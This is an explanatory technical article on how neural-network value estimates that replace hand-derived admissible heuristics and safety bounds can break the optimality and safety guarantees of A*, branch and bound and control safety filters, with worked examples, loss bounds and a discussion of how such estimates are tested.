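# Keeping safety guarantees when learned value estimates replace hand-derived bounds

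## What a valid bound guarantees and what a learned estimate leaves open

Search and control programs often rely on quantities that would take too much computation to find exactly, such as the number of moves needed to finish a half-solved puzzle or the distance a moving car has left to stop in. They can instead use a bound, which is a number proven to lie on a known side of the true value. That proof justifies reporting that a path is the shortest or that a state is safe. Neural networks now often supply estimates in place of these bounds. The estimates can be much closer to the true value, but they can fall on either side of it, so the old proof no longer applies.

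### A* and the open list

A* (pronounced "A-star") is an algorithm for finding the lowest-cost path through a graph, a set of states connected by steps that each have a cost. *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) described it. For every state s it reaches, A* stores g(s), the cost of the lowest-cost path found so far from the start to s, and computes h(s), an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. Their sum, f(s) = g(s) + h(s), estimates the cost of a whole route through s. The open list holds the states that A* has reached but not yet explored. A* repeatedly removes the state with the lowest f from this list and adds the states one step away, each with its own f. It stops when it removes the goal.

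An example map has a start S, a goal G and two towns between them, B and C. The roads are 3 km from S to B, 8 km from B to G, 4 km from S to C and 6 km from C to G. The value of h at each point is its straight-line distance to G, which is 7 km for S and 5 km for both B and C.

| Town removed | Open list afterwards, with f = g + h |
|---|---|
| S | B: 3 + 5 = 8; C: 4 + 5 = 9 |
| B | C: 4 + 5 = 9; G: 11 + 0 = 11 |
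| C | G: 10 + 0 = 10 |
| G | empty; the search returns the 10 km route through C |

After the second step the program already has a complete route of 11 km through B. It continues because C is still on the list at 9, so a route through C might be shorter, and it turns out to be. If the estimate at C were 8 instead of 5, it would be 2 km too high, because the road from C to G is 6 km. C would then go onto the list at 12, and the search would remove G at 11 and stop. The program would return the 11 km route as the shortest, and nothing in the run would reveal the mistake.

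The cost-to-go h*(s) is the least cost of getting from state s to the goal. A heuristic h estimates h* to guide a search, and it is *admissible* if h(s) ≤ h*(s) at every state. A* with an admissible heuristic returns a least-cost path because, until it finishes, its list of states to expand always includes one on a least-cost path whose f (cost so far plus h) is no higher than that path's total cost.

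A heuristic is *consistent* if no step lowers it by more than the step's cost: h(s) ≤ c(s,s') + h(s') for every step from s to s'. Adding these inequalities along the lowest-cost path from s to the goal, where h = 0, gives h(s) ≤ h*(s), so a consistent heuristic is also admissible. An admissible heuristic need not be consistent. On the map above, h(S) = 10 and h(B) = 0 are both admissible, yet the estimate falls by 10 along a 3 km road. _Learning Admissible Heuristics for A*_ (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2025) explains that A* with an inconsistent heuristic may find a lower-cost path to a state it has already explored, and must then move that state back onto the open list. Reopening states takes time, but the answer stays optimal as long as the heuristic is admissible and the program allows reopening.

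### Where hand-derived bounds come from

Straight-line distance is admissible on a road map because no road between two points is shorter than the line between them. It is also consistent because, by the triangle inequality, the line from a to G is no longer than the line from a to b plus the line from b to G, and the road from a to b is at least as long as its line. Stored road distances can also provide a lower bound. If a program stores the distance d from a landmark town L to every other town, then d(L,G) ≤ d(L,s) + d(s,G), so d(L,G) − d(L,s) never exceeds the distance from s to G.

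In the 15 puzzle, fifteen numbered tiles slide around a four-by-four tray with one gap. Manhattan distance is the number of rows plus columns between each tile's current square and its goal square, summed over all the tiles. Each move shifts one tile by one square, so no solution can use fewer moves than this total.

Pattern databases get their bounds from a simplified copy of the problem. *Optimal Search with Neural Networks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. Six items in a row have 720 arrangements, but if three of the items become indistinguishable blanks, only 120 remain. A computer can find the exact distance to the goal for each of the 120 and store it in a table. During the search, it blanks out the same three items in the current state, looks up the result in the table, and uses the stored distance as h. Every move in the full puzzle corresponds to a move in the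 simplified one or to no change. Any solution of the full puzzle therefore also solves the simplified puzzle, so the shortest solution of the simplified puzzle cannot be longer than that of the full puzzle.

The method works even on very large problems. A table for the eight corner pieces of a Rubik's Cube has about 88 million entries, while the whole cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ states. Korf used tables of this kind in *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases* to find the first optimal solutions to randomly scrambled cubes. Their median length was apparently 18 moves. When memory is short, a programmer can merge groups of entries and keep the lowest value in each group, which makes the heuristic weaker but keeps it admissible.

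### The same inequality in branch and bound and in control

Branch and bound is a method for problems with too many candidate solutions to try one by one, such as choosing sites for warehouses. In the version used in *First-Order Primal-Dual Repairs for Scalable Branch and Bound* (Pivi, Liu and Lodi, 2026), the program splits the candidates into smaller and smaller groups and computes a lower bound on the cost of any candidate in each group. If that bound exceeds the cost of the best solution found so far, the program discards (prunes) the whole group. The lower bound usually comes from dropping the requirement that decisions be whole numbers, since allowing half a warehouse to be built cannot raise the best cost.

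Suppose a program is minimizing an objective, its best solution so far has a value of 50, and the best solution in some group has a value of 47. A lower bound of 42 is 5 too low and keeps the group in the search. An estimate of 52 is off by the same amount, but it removes the group, and the program may finish by certifying 50 as optimal.

This difficulty also arises without machine learning. Pivi and colleagues use fast approximate solvers, whose intermediate values may lie above the true minimum for the group, so they have to repair those values before using them to prune. Their bounds come from the dual problem, a companion maximisation in which any point that satisfies the constraints gives a valid lower bound on the minimum, even if the point is far from optimal. A nearly optimal point that slightly violates the constraints is not guaranteed to give a valid bound.

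When the aim is to maximise, the program instead needs an upper bound on the value of the solutions in each group, and the dangerous error is an estimate that is too low. In *Neural Dual Bounds*, Vyas, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) look for the most probable assignment of values to the variables of a statistical model. They warn that branch and bound may prune the best solution if a learned upper bound is wrong on even a small fraction of queries.

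In control, the decision hangs on a sign. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, start from a failure set, the states that a system must never enter, and a function l(x) that is negative inside the failure set and in practice usually measures the distance to its edge. The safety value function V(x) asks for the best that any controller can do about the worst moment ahead:

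V(x) = max over controls of ( min over future times of l ).

Some control strategy can keep the system out of the failure set indefinitely if V(x) ≥ 0, but none can if V(x) < 0. The running example is a small car on a race track with an acceleration limit of 1 m/s². The region where V ≥ 0 shrinks away from the track's edges as the car's speed rises, because a faster car needs more room to stop. A car heading straight at a wall at speed v needs v²/2 metres to stop when braking at 1 m/s², so its safety value at distance d from the wall is d − v²/2. At 1.5 m/s and one metre from the wall, this value is −0.125, which means the car can no longer stop in time.

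A safety filter uses this sign while the system runs. It leaves an ordinary controller in charge until V falls to zero, then overrides it with the control that steers hardest away from failure. If a network outputs +0.1 for the car one metre from the wall, the filter does nothing, and a later override cannot prevent the crash. An estimate that is too low only makes the filter brake early. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes the same asymmetry for learned safety values in general, where overestimates let unsafe states pass as safe and underestimates make the filter treat more states as unsafe than necessary.

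An *unsafe-direction error* is an error on the side that breaks the guarantee. Overestimates are unsafe for a cost-to-go, a lower bound in a minimisation or a safety value, while underestimates are unsafe for an upper bound in a maximisation. The unsafe direction depends on how a program uses the number, so the name of the quantity does not always identify it. For example, a learned critic, a trained model that estimates how good or how safe a state or action is, may predict a reward. An overestimate is unsafe if the program relies on getting at least that much reward, but an underestimate is unsafe if the program uses the prediction as an upper bound for pruning.

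### How networks came to supply the number

The cost-to-go h* is zero at the goal. Elsewhere it satisfies the Bellman equation, which sets h*(s) to the smallest value of c(s,s') + h*(s') over all steps from s. Value iteration, the classical way to compute h*, stores a table with a value for every state and applies the equation to the whole table repeatedly, and the values converge to h*. A Rubik's Cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ states, too many for any computer to store such a table. A neural network can replace the table, but _A* Search Without Expansions_ (2021), which trains one using the same equation, reports that convergence to h* is then no longer guaranteed.

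Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues (2019) built DeepCubeA, the best-known early system of this kind, and described it in *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search*. They scrambled a solved cube by a random number of moves, applied the Bellman rule to the scrambled state using the network's current estimates, and trained the network to reduce the mean squared difference between its output and the result. The trained network then served as h in a weighted form of A*, which ranks states by λg + h, with λ between zero and one, and so can give the estimate more weight relative to the path cost g. The network took up 0.06 GB, compared with 182 GB for the strongest table-based solver they compared it with. DeepCubeA found a shortest path for 60.3% of its test cubes, and its developers state that, unlike the table-based solvers, it does not guarantee an optimal solution.

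Safety values also came to be learned, because computing them directly becomes impractical for systems with many variables. In discrete time, V(x) is the smaller of l(x) and the best V that any control can reach at the next step. The classical method solves such equations on a grid. With 81 points for each variable, a three-variable system needs about half a million grid points, and a thirteen-variable drone model like the one Givens and colleagues use would need more than 6 × 10²⁴. DeepReach, the method they build on, replaces the grid with a network and trains it to satisfy the equation as closely as possible, penalizing errors in either direction equally.

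This kind of training makes errors small on average but does not keep them on one side. Squared error penalizes an estimate that is 1 too low as much as one that is 1 too high. Suppose a network cannot tell two states apart, and their true costs-to-go are 10 and 14. If both are equally common in training, the output with the least squared error is 12, which is 2 too high for the nearer state, and more examples of the same two states will not change it. Higher accuracy does not guarantee admissibility either. A network that is always within 0.1 of h*, but errs upward as often as downward, overestimates half of all states. The heuristic h = 0 has a very large average error but is admissible everywhere.

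*Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (Sahay, 2026) attributes the overestimates of systems like DeepCubeA to symmetric training losses and standard Bellman updates. Similarly, in control, *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) argues that when a network must cover many arrangements of obstacles, its error "carries no preferred sign", so in rare arrangements it marks some unsafe states as safe without any warning.

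### What is promised, and for which cases

"Safe" means different things in search and in control. A path search is safe when the guarantee about its answer is true, for instance that the path is the shortest or at most 1.2 times as long as the shortest, even if the road itself is dangerous. A controller is safe when the system stays out of the failure set. Both kinds of safety are relative to a model. A proof about a map does not cover a road that the map leaves out, and a safety value computed for dry tyres may be far too high on ice.

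A guarantee also has a range over which it holds. Four kinds of guarantee are in use, and papers about learned bounds do not always distinguish them.

| Promise | What holds |
|---|---|
| For every state | The inequality holds at all states in a stated set |
| For most states | A state drawn at random from a stated source violates the inequality with probability at most ε |
| For most whole runs | On a problem drawn at random from a stated source, the claim about the answer is true with probability at least 1 − α |
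| On the cases tested | Nobody found a violation among the N cases examined |

Manhattan distance and pattern databases never overestimate the distance to the goal, whatever the state. A network can offer the same guarantee if someone checks its output for every possible input. Li and colleagues reject anything weaker, writing that "High probability is not good enough for A*". They train a network to reproduce a pattern database, compare its output with every entry in the table, and choose a cut-off low enough that no output exceeds its entry. Each state of the full puzzle maps to one of those entries, so checking the table covers the full puzzle too.

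Futuhi and Sturtevant's training method reduces the share of overestimated entries in tables for the Rubik's Cube to around one in a million, but does not eliminate them. A search that looked up five million states and met overestimates at that rate would encounter about five. On the four-town map, a single overestimate was enough to make the search miss the shortest route.

A guarantee about whole runs covers the result the user receives, and it does not follow directly from an error rate per state. A run can succeed despite many overestimates, since those far from the best route may change nothing, but one in a bad place can spoil a run even when millions of other estimates are sound. Conformal prediction uses errors on held-out cases with known answers to produce a bound that holds with a chosen probability. It can support a guarantee about states or about runs, depending on whether the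 held-out cases are single states or whole problems. As Vyas and colleagues point out, it still permits violations at the chosen rate.

Sahay's result belongs in the last row of the table because it reports only that no violations of admissibility were observed under the evaluation protocol. Such a result can support a guarantee for most states, but only if the test states are drawn independently from the same source as the real cases. Even then, 10,000 tests without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate of about 3 in 10,000. The tests also need a reliable value to compare the network's output with. Sahay sets the safety margin by comparing the output with the number of scrambling moves, which is never below the true cost-to-go and may be well above it. Sahay describes the resulting margin as conservative, but this comparison can miss overestimates, so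 the margin may be too small. For example, a cube scrambled by ten moves may be only six moves from solved. If the network outputs nine, its estimate is three too high, but the comparison shows no overestimate.

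## How much harm an overestimate does

On the four-town map, an estimate 2 km too high at C made the search return a route 1 km longer than the shortest. A small change to the proof that A* finds shortest paths shows that, if the program reopens states, the extra length never exceeds the largest overestimate on a shortest path. Branch and bound has a similar limit. Neither limit covers a network that wrongly labels a state as a dead end. In control, a tiny error can break a safety guarantee.

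### A graph with two routes

A smaller graph has two routes from S to G. The route through A has steps costing 2 and 3, for a total of 5. The route through B has steps costing 3 and 4, for a total of 7. The estimates h(B) = 4 and h(G) = 0 are exact. The true cost-to-go from A is 3, and only the estimate h(A) varies.

| h(A) | Overestimate at A | f(A) | f(B) | Removed after S | Cost returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
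| 3 | 0 | 5 | 7 | A | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 7 | A | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 8 | 7 | B | 7 |
| 100 | 97 | 102 | 7 | B | 7 |

With h(A) = 4, the heuristic is inadmissible, but the search still returns the right answer. With h(A) = 6, the search explores B first and puts G on the list at 7. Because 7 is below A's 8, the search stops and returns 7, so an overestimate of 3 makes the answer 2 too high. Raising h(A) to 100 does no further harm, because the search can still reach G through B for a total of 7.

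### The bound and its proof

Let C* be the cost of the best path, C the cost of the path returned, and g*(s) the least cost of getting from the start to s. Futuhi and Sturtevant prove that A* with reopening satisfies

C − C* ≤ max over states s on an optimal path of ( h(s) − h*(s) ).

The heuristic must be zero at the goal and finite at every state from which the goal is reachable.

The proof concerns the moment when the search is about to remove the goal. By a lemma from Hart and colleagues, any least-cost path then contains a state s that is on the open list with its correct cost, g(s) = g*(s). This s comes right after the last state on the path that the search has already explored at its correct cost. There is always such an explored state, since the start has cost zero. Exploring it gave s its correct cost too, because any part of a least-cost path is itself a least-cost path. The search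 has not yet explored s at that cost, since s comes after the last state for which it has, so s must be on the open list. This step needs reopening, since the search may have explored s earlier at a higher cost.

The search chose the goal over s, so f(G) ≤ f(s). Since h(G) = 0, f(G) is simply C, and therefore

C ≤ g*(s) + h(s) = g*(s) + h*(s) + ( h(s) − h*(s) ) = C* + ( h(s) − h*(s) ).

The last step holds because s lies on a least-cost path. If no state on the path has an overestimate, then C = C*, which is the classical optimality result.

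The loss can equal the bound. With h(A) = 5, both A and B enter the list at 7. If the program happens to take B first and then prefers goals in a tie, it returns 7, and the loss of 2 is exactly the overestimate. (The published proof writes a strict "<" at this point, which fails for ties, but the theorem itself correctly has "≤".)

The same argument shows that overestimates do not add up along the path. If every state on a twenty-move solution is 1 too high, the loss is still at most 1. The estimate at the start never matters, because the search removes the start first whatever its value. If a problem has several optimal paths, one path without overestimates is enough to guarantee an optimal solution, since the proof works for any of them.

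An overestimate smaller than the gap between the lowest solution cost and the next lowest cannot change the cost of the answer. This gap is 2 on the small graph and at least 2 in the 15 puzzle. Each move in the puzzle shifts the empty square between light and dark squares of an imagined chessboard, so the lengths of any two solutions from the same start differ by an even number. A search using a network whose overestimates stay below 2 moves would therefore still find shortest solutions.

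Programmers often set h(G) to zero even when the network outputs another value there. A constant error everywhere is harmless, but correcting it only at the goal turns it into an overestimate everywhere else. Sakaue and Oki (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Learning Heuristic Functions for Greedy-Best-First and A* Search*, derive a version of the bound that drops the condition h(G) = 0 and subtracts h(G) from the error at s. Suppose a network outputs h(A) = 6 and h(G) = 3, both 3 too high. If the program leaves h(G) at 3, G enters the list through B at 10, so the search removes A first, at 8, and finds the route of cost 5. If the program sets h(G) to zero, G enters at 7, and the search returns the route of cost 7 before it removes A.

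### Limits in proportion to the cost

Errors of learned estimates often grow with distance, so a limit in percent may fit them better. Suppose h(s) ≤ w·h*(s) at every state on an optimal path, for some w ≥ 1. The same open state s then gives

C ≤ g*(s) + w·h*(s) ≤ w·( g*(s) + h*(s) ) = w·C*.

With h(A) = 6, the estimate at A is twice the true value, so w = 2 and the cost is guaranteed to be at most 10. The additive bound gives 5 + 3 = 8, which is tighter here because the error affects only the last 3 units of the path.

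*Alternative Forms of Bounded Suboptimal Search* (Valenzano, Jabbari Arfaee et al., 2012) covers both forms with one theorem. If the number that ranks the states never exceeds φ( g(s) + h*(s) ) for some function φ, the search returns a solution with cost at most φ(C*). Choosing φ(x) = x + γ gives the additive form, and φ(x) = w·x gives the multiplicative one.

Weighting the estimate also multiplies its errors. DeepCubeA ranks nodes by λg + h, which gives the same order as g + h/λ. If its network's estimates were never more than 10% too high and λ were 0.5, its solutions would be guaranteed to be at most 1.1/0.5 = 2.2 times as long as the shortest one.

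These theorems are useful only when a limit on the overestimates is known, and training a network does not provide one. Valenzano, Jabbari Arfaee and colleagues impose a limit by capping the unreliable heuristic at γ above an admissible one, so it never overestimates by more than γ.

### When the program does not reopen states

Many programs never explore a state twice, because in the worst case A* with reopening takes a number of steps exponential in the number of states. Valenzano, Sturtevant and Schaeffer measured the effect of reopening in *Worst-Case Solution Quality Analysis When Not Re-Expanding Nodes in Best-First Search* (2014). They ran 35,360 pathfinding problems, using maps with random obstacles on 40% of the squares. With a consistent heuristic multiplied by 10, the search explored states 3.28 times as often as ordinary A*, and 91% of those explorations were repeats. Without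 reopening, it explored states 0.30 times as often as A*.

The price is a weaker guarantee. It depends on the inconsistency of each step, which is the amount by which the estimate falls beyond the step's cost:

INC(s,s') = max( h(s) − h(s') − c(s,s'), 0 ).

If the search does not reopen states, the loss is at most the sum of these amounts along an optimal path, excluding the first step. That step does not count because the search always explores the start first, which immediately gives the next state its correct cost. The following example path from Valenzano, Sturtevant and Schaeffer has a total cost of 19.

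| State | h | h* | h − h* | Cost of next step | Inconsistency of next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 18 | 19 | −1 | 2 | 2 (not counted) |
| 1 | 14 | 17 | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 11 | 16 | −5 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | +2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | +4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 (goal) | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |

The largest overestimate is 4, so A* with reopening returns a path of cost at most 23. The counted inconsistencies add up to 6, so a search without reopening may return a path of cost up to 25. To show that such losses occur, the paper adds detours around the inconsistent parts of the path. The search without reopening then reaches state 2 by a detour, explores it with too high a path cost and never corrects that cost. It returns a path of cost just under 25, while A* with reopening returns one of cost just under 23 on the same graph.

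Sakaue and Oki prove that the summed bound also holds with reopening. With reopening, however, it is never tighter than Futuhi and Sturtevant's bound, because an overestimate at a state cannot exceed the sum of the inconsistencies between that state and the goal.

Reopening can make a large difference to the bound for a learned heuristic, because network errors tend to fluctuate. Take a path of twenty unit steps on which the estimate is alternately 1 too high and 1 too low, starting with 1 too high at the first state after the start. Every second step then has an inconsistency of 2, except the last, which has 1. The loss is at most 1 with reopening, but the bound rises to 19 without it. Even an admissible heuristic loses its guarantee without reopening. Valenzano, Sturtevant and Schaeffer construct a graph containing a path of six unit steps, along which the estimate alternates between the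 exact value and zero. Without reopening, the search returns a solution with a cost of nearly 12 instead of 6.

Typical losses are much smaller than these bounds. On the pathfinding problems with a weight of 10, the summed bound allowed solutions 475% above the best cost, but the solutions found were 18% above it without reopening and 12% above it with reopening. A low measured loss on one set of maps does not guarantee a low loss on another.

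### The same limit for branch and bound

Suppose a network supplies the lower bounds in branch and bound, and its output never exceeds the true best cost by more than ε for any group of candidates that contains an optimal solution.

Follow one optimal solution, with cost z*, through the run. As the program splits groups, this solution always lies in exactly one of them. If no group containing it is ever discarded, the program eventually finds a solution of cost z* and loses nothing. Otherwise, at some point the program discards the group that contains it. Let U be the cost of the best solution found by then, and L the network's output for the group. The program discarded the group because U < L. The best cost in the group is z*, so L ≤ z* + ε, and therefore

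U < L ≤ z* + ε.

From then on U can only fall, so the final answer has an objective value below z* + ε. The errors again do not add up, however many groups the program discards, because it can discard this solution only once. The argument requires that the program keep every candidate when it splits a group and compute the objective values of complete solutions exactly.

The two-route graph fits this description if one group holds the routes through A and the other holds those through B. With h(A) = 6, the lower bound for the first group is 2 + 6 = 8. If the program has already found the route of cost 7, it discards the first group and misses a route that is better by 2. This loss is less than the overestimate of 3. With h(A) = 4, the bound is 6, so the program keeps the group. In a maximisation the signs reverse, and an upper bound that is ε too low can make the result at most ε worse.

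The program may also be wrong when it reports that no better solution exists, since there could be one up to ε cheaper. Someone who wants a good warehouse plan may accept that error, but it would invalidate work whose purpose is the lower bound itself, such as a proof that no plan can cost less than a given budget.

### Errors that no small limit contains

A finite overestimate delays a state but leaves it on the open list. Suppose the road from B to G has length 1,000 instead of 4, with h(B) still 4. With h(A) = 6, the search explores B first and adds G to the list with priority 1,003. It then removes A, which has priority 8, and finds the route of length 5.

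If the network instead labels A a dead end, which is equivalent to setting h(A) to infinity, the program drops A and returns the route of cost 1,003. The loss, 998 here, depends only on the cost of the alternative route. If there is no road from B to G, the program reports that no route exists. With a finite estimate, even a million, it would still have returned to A once the list held nothing else. Futuhi and Sturtevant therefore require that the heuristic never give an infinite value to a state from which the goal is reachable, as do Valenzano, Sturtevant and Schaeffer.

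A cut-off can have the same effect even when every estimate is finite. Suppose a program must decide whether a route of cost 6 or less exists, and it discards every state with f above 6. With h(A) = 6, it discards A at f = 8 and B at f = 7 and answers "no", although a route of cost 5 exists. An overestimate of 3 is enough to make the answer wrong, and the size of the overestimate can't bound the error in a yes-or-no answer.

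Safety values work like this cut-off, because a safety filter uses only their sign. In the earlier example of a car one metre from a wall, the network's output of +0.1 was 0.225 above the true safety value. If the error stays the same, the filter starts braking only when the true value has fallen to −0.225, and the car then needs 22.5 cm more room to stop than it has.

If the failure set began at a painted line, the car would overrun the line by 22.5 cm, and a smaller error would mean a smaller overrun. More generally, if the estimate is never more than ε too high and the override steers as well as possible, the system goes no deeper than ε into the failure set. If the line were a wall, the car would hit it at about 0.67 m/s. A smaller ε makes the collision gentler, but no ε above zero guarantees that the car never touches the wall. Unlike A*, which can go back to a state it has passed over,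 the car cannot return to the point where braking would have worked.

### Which errors to look for

If a search reopens states and never drops a live state, only overestimates on an optimal path can make its answer worse than optimal. Underestimates on that path don't harm the answer, and errors elsewhere affect the running time. On the original two-route graph with h(A) = 4, setting h(B) to 1,000 leaves the answer at 5. Setting h(B) to zero makes the search explore B before A, which wastes a step, but it still returns 5.

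A wrong answer requires overestimates on an optimal path, but such overestimates do not always cause one. Sakaue and Oki construct a family of small problems that share one set of estimates. In each problem, every optimal path passes through a state whose estimate is at least 2 too high. By adjusting the estimates, they can make A* return a path of three steps instead of two on any chosen subset of the problems and solve the rest correctly. The order of the estimates determines which problems fail, so counting overestimates is not enough to predict the number of wrong answers.

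The harm depends on how far an estimate exceeds h*, the true distance to the goal, but the error given in a training report may be measured against something else. Futuhi and Sturtevant count errors against their pattern databases. Entries in their database for the cube's corners average 8.76 moves, while the median true distance for Korf's scrambled cubes is about 18. For most scrambled cubes, an output one move above the table entry would therefore still be well below the true distance. Close to the goal, the entry can equal the true distance, and the same error would then produce an overestimate.

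The theorem suggests a test on problems whose optimal solutions are known, which is to compare the network's output with the remaining cost at every state along each solution. The remaining cost is exactly h*, so the comparison needs no further search, and the largest overestimate on each path bounds the loss on that problem. Futuhi and Sturtevant average this maximum over training problems to bound the expected loss on new ones. The test problems should have the same kinds of starts and goals as the real ones, because a state far from every optimal path in one set of problems may be on an optimal path in another.

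## Testing an estimate on states unlike its training data

DeepCubeA found a shortest solution for 99.4% of 500 randomly scrambled 15 puzzles, but for only 3 of the 17 arrangements farthest from the goal. Someone who saw only the first figure would expect it to find a shortest solution almost every time. Evaluating a learned estimate requires true values to compare it with and test states that resemble those that will arise in use, including problems larger or harder than those in training.

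### Obtaining the true costs

The most direct test compares the network's output for each problem with an exact solver's result. Agostinelli and colleagues did this for 100,000 scrambled cubes. Their exact solver takes about 2.2 seconds on a typical cube, but nearly four hours on each of three cubes that are 26 quarter turns from solved, the greatest distance possible. For the 24 puzzle, an exact solver takes about 70 minutes on average and took five days in the worst case they saw. For the 35 puzzle, no practical exact solver exists. Exact tests are therefore hardest to run on the problems where a learned estimate would help most. The grid method for safety values has the same limitation.

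If the state space is small, a breadth-first search outward from the goal gives the true cost of every state. Sahay did this for a 3×3 version of Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light switches it and its neighbours and the aim is to turn every light off. A network trained with squared error overestimated the cost of 69 of the 512 states (13.48%). But Sahay also reports no overestimates for this kind of network in a test on 10,000 random scrambles. The two results conflict, and Sahay does not explain why. That many scrambles should have reached nearly all 512 states, even though scrambling favours some states over others (a tenth of the scrambles, for example, were a single press, which can reach only nine states).

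For a 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube, Sahay had no exact costs and instead used the length of the solution found with the calibrated heuristic. That solution is guaranteed to be the shortest only if the heuristic never overestimates, so the check relies on the property it is meant to test. Where there was no such solution, Sahay used the number of scrambling moves, which can hide overestimates. This cube has 3.7 million states, few enough for an ordinary computer to find all the true costs by breadth-first search.

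### Counting errors by direction and distance

Overestimates should be counted separately, because an average error mixes them with harmless underestimates. On the 100,000 cubes, DeepCubeA's network overestimated about a third of the time, but by more than one move only 2.6% of the time. The second figure matters more for the guarantee because, as in the 15 puzzle, any two solutions to the same cube differ in length by an even number, so overestimates below 2 cannot make ordinary A* with reopening return a longer solution. The test cubes had between 1 and 30 random moves, the same range as in training, so both figures describe states like those the network was trained on.

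Checking only whether solutions are shortest can miss overestimates. On the 8 puzzle, a 3×3 version of the 15 puzzle, Sahay's squared-error network overestimated the solution length for 34% of the starting states, yet every search returned a shortest solution. One reason is that the estimate for the starting state never affects the answer. The problems were also easy, and the searches explored only about 12 states on average.

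The count should be broken down by distance to the goal. Agostinelli and colleagues trained a second network directly on exact costs. It was more accurate than DeepCubeA's network on cubes scrambled 20 or more times, but a greedy search guided by it did worse on cubes with fewer scrambles. They suspect that the second network overestimated the costs of cubes close to the goal. An average over all distances could show an improvement while the estimates near the goal got worse. The same error is also proportionally larger near the goal. An estimate 2 too high is 50% too high at a true cost of 4, but 10% too high at a true cost of 20.

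### What a test without violations shows

Suppose a network overestimates the values of a fraction p of the states from some source. A test on N states drawn independently from that source finds no overestimates with probability (1 − p)^N. This probability falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is close to 3/N because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if the test finds no overestimates, the true rate is below about 3/N, at 95% confidence.

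Even after 10,000 tests without an overestimate, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000, which can be too high for a search. DeepCubeA generated an average of 6.6 million states per cube, so at that rate it would overestimate about 2,000 of them. Lowering the limit to one state per cube would require about 20 million tests without an overestimate. At 2.2 seconds per test, the exact solver would need about 17 months.

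The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. States from the same solution path are often similar and share the same errors, so 10,000 states from 500 solutions may provide little more evidence than 500 independent tests. The calculation also assumes that the test results were not used to choose the network. Out of fifty networks that each overestimate 3 states in 10,000, two or three would pass a test of 10,000 states by luck. If a developer kept one of these because it passed, its perfect score would not show that it overestimates fewer states than the others.

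The limit applies only to states from the same source as the test states. Suppose 1 state in 5,000 from that source belongs to a class on which the network always overestimates. A test of 10,000 states has a 13.5% chance of including none of them. The network could therefore pass the test without a single overestimate, yet overestimate at least half the time in actual use if half the states there belong to that class. Independent draws from one source cannot support a claim about another, although Sahay writes that a larger validation set raises confidence about the violation rate "out-of-distribution". *Beyond Single-Step Updates* (Hadar, Agostinelli and Shperberg, 2025) points out that even on ordinary problems, a search visits states with low estimates more often than random sampling does.

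A random test can easily miss a rare class of states. The 15 puzzle, for example, has about 10¹³ arrangements, and 17 of them are 80 moves from the goal, the greatest distance possible. A test of 500 arrangements drawn uniformly at random has less than a one in a billion chance of including any of these 17.

### How often learned solvers find shortest solutions

DeepCubeA's developers added the hardest arrangements as separate tests.

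| Test problems | Number | Shortest solution found |
|---|---|---|
| 15 puzzle, random | 500 | 99.4% |
| 15 puzzle, farthest from the goal | 17 | 17.65% |
| 24 puzzle, random | 500 | 96.98% |
| Rubik's Cube, random | 1,000 | 60.3% |
| Rubik's Cube, farthest from the goal | 3 | 100% |

On the hardest 15-puzzle states, DeepCubeA's solutions averaged 82.8 moves, while the shortest solutions take 80. On the random cubes, 36.4% of its solutions were two moves too long and 3.3% were four moves too long. It found shortest solutions for all its 7×7 Lights Out problems. Its results on the three hardest cubes show that it does not always fail on states far from the goal, although three cases are very few.

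These percentages describe the whole program, so they are not the network's error rates. DeepCubeA multiplies the path cost by 0.6 on the cube and by 0.8 on the 15 puzzle. With a weight of 0.6, even an admissible heuristic guarantees only that the solution is at most 1.67 times as long as the shortest. Some of the long solutions may therefore come from the weighting, which may also lengthen solutions more on an 80-move problem than on a typical 52-move one.

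Later work improved slightly on the cube result. The method in *Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube* (2021) found shortest solutions for 69.6% of 1,000 cubes, compared with 65.0% for DeepCubeA's public code, which was somewhat above the rate its developers had published. The 2021 method's solutions averaged 21.26 moves, compared with an optimal average of 20.64.

*Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge* (2018) reports that DeepCube, an earlier system from DeepCubeA's developers, matched the optimal solution in 74% of cases, a higher rate than either. But the median solution in that test was only 13 moves long, while DeepCubeA's cubes needed 20.67 moves on average. Without results for each distance, the two percentages don't show which system is better.

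### Planning problems larger than those in training

DeepCubeA needs a new network for each size of puzzle, because the size fixes the number of inputs. Research on planning often uses networks that accept any number of objects, so a program can train on small problems and run on large ones. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) tested such a network on ten families of problems from a 2023 planning competition. Each family has 90 test problems, many far larger than any in training.

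The network estimates the remaining cost after each possible action. The researchers used these estimates in a greedy program and in a weighted A* search. The greedy program takes the action with the best estimate at every step. The A* search doubles the weight of the estimates and compares actions from all the states it has reached so far.

| Problem family | Largest in training | Largest in test | Solved greedily | Solved by weighted A* |
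|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 objects | 488 objects | 100% | 79% |
| Spanner (collecting tools for repairs) | 28 objects | 833 objects | 100% | 27% |
| Miconic (moving lift passengers) | 21 objects | 681 objects | 100% | 98% |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 34 objects | 453 objects | 73% | 57% |
| Satellite (scheduling observations) | 27 objects | 596 objects | 61% | 33% |
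| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 11×11 grid | 99×99 grid | 14% | 32% |

The greedy results in the first three families are strong evidence that a network can learn something that carries over to much larger problems. Weighted A* used the same network but did worse than the greedy program in eight of the ten families.

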